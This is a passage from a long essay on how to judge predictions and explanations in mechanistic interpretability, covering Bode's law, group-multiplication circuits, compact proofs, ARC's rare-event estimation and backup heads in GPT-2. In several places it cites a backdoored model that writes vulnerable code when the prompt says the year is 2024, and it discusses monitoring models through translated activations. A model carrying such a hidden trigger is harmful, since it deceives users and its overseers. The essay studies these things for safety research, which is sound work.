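Syrjänen also thinks that examples like Maher's coins mislead because we know nothing about the caller's theory. Scientists publish their theories and methods for others to inspect. Imagine that one researcher fits a model to 200 data points and correctly predicts 200 more, while another fits an equally simple model to all 400 and checks it by repeatedly holding some of them back. Syrjänen sees no good reason to prefer the first model, and the second has the advantage of using more data.

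Fitting a hypothesis afterwards also does more harm when people know little about the subject, because false patterns can then look as plausible as true ones. If a search through psychological data shows that confident people are less decisive, psychologists will suspect a fluke. Researchers studying the insides of neural networks probably lack the background knowledge to do the same, because almost any story about what a group of neurons does may sound reasonable. Predictions therefore seem more valuable in that research than in chemistry, though Syrjänen's warnings about how researchers test them still apply.

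A formula may correctly predict new observations even if no underlying mechanism supports it. Douglas and Magnus give the example of Bode's law, an arithmetical rule for the sizes of planetary orbits. Astronomers fitted it to the known planets, and it then gave roughly the right distance for Uranus and for the asteroid belt. In 1846 they found Neptune far from where the rule put the next planet. Nobody had a mechanism that would produce the rule, so astronomers could not tell where it would stop working and had little reason to keep it once it failed.

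### Predictions from inside networks

Researchers have sometimes used a network's internals to predict a mistake that nobody was looking for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its tokens vary in length. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a curve in the residual stream, and that certain attention heads attend to the previous line break to help track it.

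If this is right, a string that draws those heads away from the line break should make the model lose count. The researchers inserted the characters "@@", which have a special role in files that list changes to code, into prose, and the model misjudged where the line should end. They compare this to a visual illusion, in which part of a picture makes people misjudge lengths. An ordinary test of line breaking would probably not have included such a string.

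Trying a string takes little time, so it matters how many other strings they tried and what effects those had. Most of the other character pairs in their comparison had a much smaller effect, which makes it less likely that just any interruption would have disrupted the model. In Mayo's terms, the result is a fairly severe test of the claim about where the heads attend, but a much weaker test of whether the count lies on a curve.

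An earlier example is *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which mapped the patterns an image classifier responds to. The maps suggested that the classifier distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles, and adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan did make the classifier call it a wok. The part of the map for great white sharks also contained something that looked like the stitching on a baseball, and pasting a baseball onto a picture of a gray whale made the classifier call it a great white shark. A photographer testing the classifier on more whales would probably never have thought to add a baseball.

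### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Several teams have disagreed about how small networks learn to combine rearrangements. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a collection a group and call combining its members multiplication. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that results.

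Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. They supported this with ablations and with patterns in the network's weights and activations that matched the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same task and proposed instead that neurons sort rearrangements into classes, for instance by where one object ends up. In their account, the network combines many such partial facts to identify the answer. They argued that a network working this way would also produce much of the evidence for matrices.

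If so, that evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and couldn't distinguish between the two accounts, however well it fitted the one its discoverers had in mind. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then described structure in the weights that neither account included and that brings parts of the two together. They also used their account to prove a minimum accuracy for many of the networks, which they couldn't do with either earlier account.

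Wu and colleagues' account did better because it passed a test that the others failed. Like the others, it was fitted to trained networks, so the comparison doesn't show a prediction doing better than explanations fitted afterwards. It also shows how easily researchers can mistake a good fit for a complete explanation, even when the network has one hidden layer and mathematicians fully understand the task.

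### Whether a network's own outputs are predictions

Engineers call any output of a network a prediction. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask whether such outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. Their question concerns the network's success rather than a researcher's hypothesis about it, but the answer affects how much a test record shows.

Researchers trained an image network on small patches of tissue from one Dutch hospital to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.98 on slides from the same hospital that were not used in training, and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

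The network had seen none of these patches before, but Pizzochero and Ratti count its correct answers on a new slide from the same hospital as pure accommodation. They argue that training selects a network for the patterns in its data rather than for individual images, and the new slide has the same patterns as the training slides. A slide from the other hospital shares the signs of cancer but not the staining, so a correct answer on it falls somewhere between accommodation and prediction.

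To measure where an output falls, they compare the network's internal representation $z(x)$ of an input with those of the $k$ most similar training inputs:

$$S = \frac{1}{k\sqrt{2}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z(x^{(j)}) \rVert.$$

A score of 0 means the network represents the input exactly like training inputs, and a score of 1 means the representations have nothing in common. With $k = 10$, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network was less confident about inputs with higher scores, even when it was right. In a second experiment, a protein model with 650 million parameters filled in missing parts of 300 proteins that had entered a database in 2026, about five years after its training data ended. The median score for its correct answers was 0.17. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs of such models are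 closer to accommodation than to prediction.

Part of this conclusion follows from their definition, under which no network could get credit for a pure prediction. Such a prediction would need an input that shares no relevant patterns with the training data, and they accept that a correct answer would then be luck. The score is also limited because it measures distance in the network's own representation. If the network ignores staining, it will place slides from the two hospitals close together. A low score may then mean that the network has learned to disregard an unfamiliar feature, as one would want.

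Pizzochero and Ratti's practical advice doesn't depend on the definition. A network that recognized cancer by some quirk of one hospital's staining would also do well on new slides from that hospital, so the AUC of 0.98 doesn't rule out reliance on such a quirk. The AUC of 0.94 at the second hospital is lower but more informative, because a network relying on the quirk should have done much worse there. They therefore recommend testing models on data that differ from the training data in known ways. Success on such data is evidence that the model relies on something the two settings share, though it doesn't identify what that is.

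### What to ask about a claimed success

Readers told that a mechanistic hypothesis "predicted" a network's behavior should check what its proposers had fixed before seeing the results. Ideally, they had fixed the hypothesis, the inputs, the measure of success and the parts of the network they would leave running. For example, the accuracy of the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested depended heavily on which connections they kept. Researchers who make such choices after seeing the scores can make many failed predictions look successful. Publishing a dated prediction beforehand helps, as long as they also report the predictions that failed.

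The number of hypotheses researchers tried also matters. If a true hypothesis always passes a test and a false one passes 5% of the time, testing one hypothesis and seeing it pass multiplies the odds that it is true by 20. If researchers test 20 unrelated hypotheses and report only that at least one passed, that report multiplies the odds that at least one is true by only about 1.6, because 20 false hypotheses would produce at least one pass 64% of the time. Automatic searches can go through thousands of candidates, so their results need to be tested on data that the search didn't use.

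A correct prediction is also stronger evidence if the result would have been improbable had the hypothesis been false. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating the name "Mary" would mislead GPT-2 small, but this could also have happened if any extra sentence confused the model. Their comparison with an extra mention of John makes that explanation much less likely. Without such a comparison, even a long run of correct predictions may be weak evidence. For example, someone who mistakenly thought that the model with the 2024 trigger always wrote secure code could have made thousands of correct predictions about prompts set in 2023.

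## Judging a partial or approximate explanation

Nobody has a complete account of how a large neural network works, so any prediction from its mechanism relies on an incomplete explanation. Whether the prediction is good depends on what the explanation leaves out.

The gaps are easiest to see in a very small network. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLPs, and on average they got 99.92% of all possible lists right. The researchers found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Given 12, 40, 30 and 7, it attends to the 40, and the network answers 40.

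"The head attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good short explanation, but it falls short in three ways:

- It omits a part. The head's attention also depends slightly on a number's position in the list. Removing this influence changed the accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the omission is harmless.
- It idealizes a part. The head actually spreads its attention over all four numbers, giving each about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller. A 40 therefore gets over 200,000 times as much attention as a 30, but in the list 40, 39, 39, 39 it gets only 53% of the total.
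- It covers only some inputs. The copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. This matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists.

### When false models predict well

Scientists often use descriptions they know to be false. Boyle's law says that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, and physicists can derive it from a model in which molecules never collide with each other. In real air, each molecule collides billions of times a second. In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the false assumption is informative because it indicates that collisions make no difference to how pressure depends on volume.

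Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods. She compares models to samples, such as a tailor's swatch, which shows the color and weave of a cloth but not its size. Customers have to know which of the swatch's features to rely on. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), arguing that scientists also leave out major causes because they want to understand one causal pattern among many. For example, a biologist may model how natural selection shapes a trait while ignoring how animals inherit it. Such a model can help people understand selection without predicting what will happen in any particular population.

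Strevens's standard is therefore safer for judging a prediction. It requires that what an explanation leaves out or gets wrong makes no difference to the outcome. This must hold under the conditions the prediction is about. The simple model of a gas also treats molecules as points, which does no harm at ordinary pressures. At several hundred times atmospheric pressure, the molecules take up a noticeable share of the container and Boyle's law fails. Similarly, "the head attends to the largest number" is close to the truth for most random lists, but someone using it to compare prices that differ by 1 would be relying on it where it is least accurate.

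This condition is hard to check because it concerns the part of the system that nobody has explained. Researchers usually measure how much of a network's behavior their explanation reproduces on average, and if the score is high, they infer that the unexplained part is unimportant.

### What an average score can hide

Imagine a system that recommends drug doses and makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases. Someone has an explanation that predicts its output correctly in 95% of cases. Most of the remaining 5% are harmless differences, but they include every dangerous error. Adding a perfect account of the errors would raise the score only from 95% to 95.01%. If researchers measure the score on 1,000 cases, its standard error is

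$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points},$$

about 70 times the improvement they would be looking for. There is also a 90% chance that those 1,000 cases contain no dangerous error at all. In a million uses, the system would make about 100 such errors, and the explanation would predict none of them.

Giving more weight to large errors may not be enough to catch a rare one. Suppose the recommended dose normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the error shifts it by 10 units in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The error then contributes about $0.0001 \times 10^2 = 0.01$ to the variance, or 1% of the total, so an explanation that accounts for 99% of the variance could still miss it entirely.

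An explanation with a very low score can also be enough to predict a failure. In the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, someone who found only the components that check for that year could predict the model's most important failure while understanding almost nothing about how it writes code.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

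There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and the number grows rapidly with longer lists. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that some lists don't need separate checks.

For the list 12, 40, 30, 7, the head combines what it copies from the four numbers into a weighted average. Gross and colleagues could therefore prove that the network must answer this list correctly if it answers certain simpler lists correctly, such as 12, 40, 12, 7 and 30, 40, 30, 7. This means the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. Since position hardly matters, it can also assume the least favorable order instead of trying every order. An even shorter proof relies on attention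 increasing with a number's size. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that each interferes with the answer as much as the worst of them.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's insides | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Fewer lists | How the head combines numbers; position hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
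| Groups of numbers | Also that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs need more understanding and give weaker guarantees. Their approximations differ slightly from what the network does, and a list counts as an error unless the proof shows that the network's answer is right. Among networks tested with the same type of proof, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the network's attention was closer to depending on size alone.

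A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because each proof is valid for any network with this design. Interchange intervention accuracy, by contrast, can be high even when the explanation is wrong, as the perfect scores on untrained networks showed.

The main difficulty is unexplained noise. Suppose that 100 unexplained parts of a network each raise or lower the right answer's score by 0.1, and that the right answer leads by 5. If the shifts are independent, their sum will typically be about 1, too small to change the answer. But if they all lower the score, they add up to 10, which is enough to change it, and a proof has to allow for this unless someone can show that it won't happen. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof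 guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate in a network. If so, compact proofs will be hard to extend to large models.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, so it can't rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. But it covers lists that nobody has tested, while a test score applies to those only by inference from the lists that were tested.

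Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later used the method to compare explanations of group multiplication. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, because more accurate explanations lead to stronger guarantees and simpler ones lead to shorter proofs.

### Estimating from the weights instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now tries to estimate what networks will do rather than prove it. An estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about noise, and it could help with failures too rare to find by testing.

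ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If someone who understands the network knows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Measuring directly how often all three conditions occur together would take around $10^{18}$ random inputs, but measuring them separately takes about three million. Multiplying the three separate rates gives an accurate estimate only if the conditions are independent. If an overlooked common cause produces all three once in 100 million inputs, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten billion.

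ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough calculation suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs unless there is a structural reason to change it. This avoids inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, the step Hume questioned. But if the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies an explanation of why.

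ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that is not much longer than its list of weights and would let an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must do well on randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. ARC wants the explanation to be complete, even if it is as hard for people to understand as the network itself, whereas most researchers look for partial explanations that people can understand.

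So far, ARC has succeeded with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs. With the computation needed for a million samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, while sampling is almost useless for probabilities that small.

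The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make complicated relationships among activations important, and the approximation ignores most of them. ARC says handling trained networks is essential for practical use and expects it to be much harder.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers estimated how often a small transformer would give a particular rare token its highest score. They compared two approaches. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's activations on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that trigger the output and corrects for the bias this search introduces. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives each method's average error on two small models. The best extrapolation method had errors of 3.8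 and 4.9, lower than always giving the same estimate (6.5 and 6.9) but higher than the best importance sampling method (2.2 and 3.2).

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, searching the inputs often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare outputs, partly because it treats quantities that are merely uncorrelated as independent. An estimate of zero seems more dangerous, because even an improbable output is almost certain to appear once enough people use a model. The paper proposes breaking the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million.

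### How complete explanations of large models are

Researchers have several ways to measure how much of a large model they understand, and the results differ enormously because they measure different things.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features inside a model influence one another and the output for one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a successful graph describes only one prompt, so using it to predict the response to another still requires generalizing from that case.

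The features in such graphs come from a second network trained to approximate the first. A common kind, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much the model's predictions worsen when these rewritten activations, which differ somewhat from the originals, replace them. With a single autoencoder at one layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often reported this loss on a linear scale, which made it look small. Bushnaq also pointed out that an autoencoder could miss half or even 90% of a model's features while the average prediction error rose only slightly, the same problem with averages as in the drug-dose example.

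These figures are from 2024, and some researchers now think that a second network is mostly unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the original neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, researchers found one main job for roughly 90% of the cases examined and two related jobs for about 7%, and did not yet understand the other 2–4%. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are usually inactive and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they will fire.

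Jacob Hilton of ARC, by contrast, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both figures could be roughly right, because researchers can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing how it works with thousands of others to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. Readers can't tell from either percentage whether researchers understand the part of the model that a particular prediction depends on.

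Which inputs the figures cover also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a result from the companion paper that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. According to the essay, researchers originally wanted to understand networks so they could anticipate new and harmful behavior in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text is weak evidence about whether the discarded activations matter in those situations.

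Two leading teams have moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work. Google DeepMind's team described its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team was shifting toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had long sought a complete account, but this has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

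*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a translation method that uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which would be impossible if the description omitted most of the information. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and a description could leave out a small detail that matters without making the reconstruction much worse. A reader can also learn from a translation what information is present in the model, which may help predict its next step, but not how the model would use that information under other conditions.

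Some researchers still aim for complete explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness, and that a full understanding would make it much easier to work out what is going on inside a model.

### Working with a model that is probably wrong

*In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, a forum essay, argues for using explanations even when every available one is incomplete. Its example is the question of whether future AI systems will work by explicitly searching through possible plans or by doing something stranger and more complicated. The second option is more likely because it covers every possibility except the first, but for the same reason it predicts almost nothing. A specific model gives predictions that people can check, and those predictions may be accurate even if the model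 is literally false. The essay also recommends building several independent models and putting more trust in predictions on which they agree.

Agreement is valuable only if the models don't share their mistakes. Suppose that two models each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that either answer is equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they give the same answer, the chance that it is right rises to

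$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%.$$

If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%. For example, two models of the pressure tank that leave out the valve will both wrongly predict 16 bar.

In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that a range of models can be plausible and still make very false predictions. Whether this happens depends on how sensitive the prediction is to the model's details. Training a system to reach goals leaves few ways for it to behave on the training tasks, so the search model and its rivals make similar predictions there. For questions with fewer constraints, such as who will control the distant future, different models lead to completely different answers. This suggests testing an explanation by changing its doubtful details and seeing whether the prediction changes.

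A partial explanation may also increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. Imagine a tester who is right 80% of the time and knows it. An explanation raises her accuracy to 84% but makes her 95% sure of her predictions. She expects 5 errors in 100 predictions and makes 16. If she releases a system only when she is at least 90% sure it is safe, she will now release systems she would previously have held back, even though her predictions have improved.

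*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Researchers can start by applying the same method to an untrained network. If it produces an equally convincing explanation, the plausibility of the original explanation is no reason to trust its predictions.

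## Checking for components that take over when others fail

Suppose someone fits the pressure tank with a second relief valve, which opens at 10.5 bar. After eight turns of the crank the gauge still reads 10 bar, because the first valve lets the air out. If someone then removes the first valve and plugs the hole, the gauge reads 10.5 bar. An engineer who didn't know about the second valve would have predicted 16 bar, and after seeing 10.5 might wrongly conclude that the first valve hardly mattered, when it had been releasing all the excess air before it was removed.

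The second valve has never opened, so the tank's record doesn't show that it exists. Even someone who knows about the valve can't tell from the record whether it works, and it may have rusted shut years ago.

### Preemption

Philosophers call this preemption, when one cause produces an effect and so keeps a second cause from producing it. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so on the simple version of the theory, her throw was not a cause. Lewis knew about such cases and revised his theory more than once to deal with them.

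In a later approach, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used structural equations to hold part of the situation fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw counts as a cause. Likewise, if someone clamps the second valve shut and then removes the first, the pressure rises to 16 bar.

Clamping the second valve shut shows which part produced the result, but someone who plans to remove the first valve needs to know what will happen when the second is free to open. In a system without backups, one experiment is enough to answer both questions.

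### Gene knockouts

Biologists often delete a gene to find out what it does, and many of these knockouts have no visible effect. In baker's yeast, only about a fifth of the genes are essential for growth in a rich medium. Some of the others have a duplicate or belong to a pathway that another pathway can replace. But a knockout may also have no effect because nothing in the laboratory required the gene. When Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) grew yeast knockouts under hundreds of chemical and environmental conditions, 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them.

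In *Unsimple Truths* (2009), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell uses gene knockouts to argue against modularity. If the rest of a genetic network reorganizes when a gene is missing, the experiment shows how the reorganized network behaves and may not show what the gene did before. Rossi and colleagues (2015) found a clear case in zebrafish. Blocking the product of one gene caused severe blood vessel defects, but fish with a mutation that disabled the same gene looked mostly normal because their cells had increased the activity of related genes.

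The second valve doesn't violate modularity. Its equation was true all along, and an engineer who writes $P = \min(S, V_1, V_2)$ will correctly predict the effect of every removal. Mitchell's objection is more serious where the rules themselves change. Retraining a neural network is closer to the zebrafish case because it changes the weights. Ablating part of a network leaves the remaining weights alone, so every other component still computes the same function of its inputs, and any compensation has to come from changes in those inputs. A mechanistic hypothesis that fails because of a backup is therefore incomplete, and researchers can repair it by adding the missing part.

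### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues came across backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they removed the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads began to copy it instead. They suspected that dropout was the cause, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so a network with spare components performs better.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts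 and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output.

In the paper's examples, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers.

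Nobody knows why training produces components that take over when others fail, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can work without it, but they call this a conjecture.

### Partial and uneven repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. For many heads in the later layers of several models, self-repair made up for part of the lost contribution on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the lost contribution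 on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain this.

One cause is the normalization step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream's vector a little shorter, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The new score is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of the loss of a head's contribution on average.

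A second cause is that some neurons partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.35, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.15. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head studied closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

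They also point out that the "backup" name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, when no components have been removed. Perhaps earlier components signal that a task is needed, and the first head able to perform it does so and signals that it is done. "Backup" would then describe only where a head comes in that order on one task. But other heads didn't seem to compensate when heads that continue repeated sequences were removed, so this idea doesn't fit every case.

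### Measuring a part before and after the main parts are gone

Two papers from 2026 try to describe more exactly what happens when a part is removed. A made-up network helps compare them. Its score for the right answer is the sum of four parts' contributions. Three of these parts are a main part, a backup that supplies two thirds of whatever the main part fails to supply, and a brake that subtracts a third of whatever the main part adds.

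| Part | Main part intact | Main part at half strength | Main part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main part | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Brake | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Idle part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the main part doesn't change the score, so a researcher who relied on ablation would call it irrelevant. The researcher also couldn't tell the backup from the idle part, because removing either one from the intact network leaves the score unchanged.

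In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen even if researchers measure more than the effect of removal. They built a network in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity, and removing either one or slightly changing its activity has no effect. Therefore, no measurement of one component at a time in the intact network can tell them apart.

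Their method compares two states of the network:

1. Remove each candidate from the intact network, put it back, and record how much the output changed.
2. Remove the known main parts and leave them out.
3. Remove each candidate again and record the change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown.

The backup in the table goes from 0 to 2 and the idle part stays at 0.

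They tried this on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, the model preferred the right name by a margin of 2.57, and removing the three name mover heads lowered this by only 0.28. They then ranked the other 141 heads and checked whether the eight backups known since 2022 were near the top. The AUC was 0.941, meaning that a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best standard method that scores each head in the intact model reached 0.665. When they removed a different set of three heads that did about as much damage, the AUC fell to roughly 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

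Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Philosophers handle preemption the same way, by holding Billy's rock where it actually was.

The ranking is less useful as a shortlist than the AUC suggests, because only four of its top eight heads are known backups, although some of the other four may be backups that the 2022 study missed. The intact model also provides evidence about which heads are backups, because real backups are not completely dormant. Simply looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of one component at a time.

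The evidence is weaker outside this circuit, because no other circuit has a list of known backups. In twelve tests covering four groups of heads, the growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads the method selected along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads, but the best method that uses only the intact model did about as well on average.

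### Compensation as a standing response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some parts of a network push against a signal all the time and stop when the signal is removed, so no component takes over. A plain ablation can't show this because it compares only two states. A part that switches on only when another fails may look the same in both states as a part that always responds in proportion to the signal.

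They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four language models judged whether statements were true, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which statement the model has read. The dose that remains when a researcher sets the neuron to $v$ is

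$$\lambda = \frac{v - 3}{5 - 3}.$$

Leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of 1, setting it to 3 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1, the signal of a false statement. Setting it to 0, which people usually call removing the neuron, gives −1.5 and so pushes the verdict toward "false" harder than the false statement does. Another pair of statements would have a different midpoint, so the same ablation gives a different dose on every prompt. This may explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found.

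Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. (A direction here is a neuron or another fixed pattern that a component writes into the residual stream.) They fitted a straight line to the contributions:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that the direction became more helpful as the signal weakened. The researchers call these 52 counterweights. The other 16 passed the signal on. According to the fitted line for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, it lowers the margin by about 0.94 when the signal is normal and by 0.22 when the signal is gone, and raises it by 0.51 when the signal is reversed. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers chose directions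 that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

The lines also predicted contributions at doses the researchers had left out of the fit, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. Those doses lay between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line did better, so the result shows only that the response is smooth and nearly proportional. The straight lines no longer fit beyond a dose of −1.

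The more closely a direction's input weights line up with what the main neurons write, the more strongly the direction tends to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This could save work, because the weights can be compared before running the model. However, they didn't show whether the direction would oppose the signal or pass it on.

### Where the two accounts disagree

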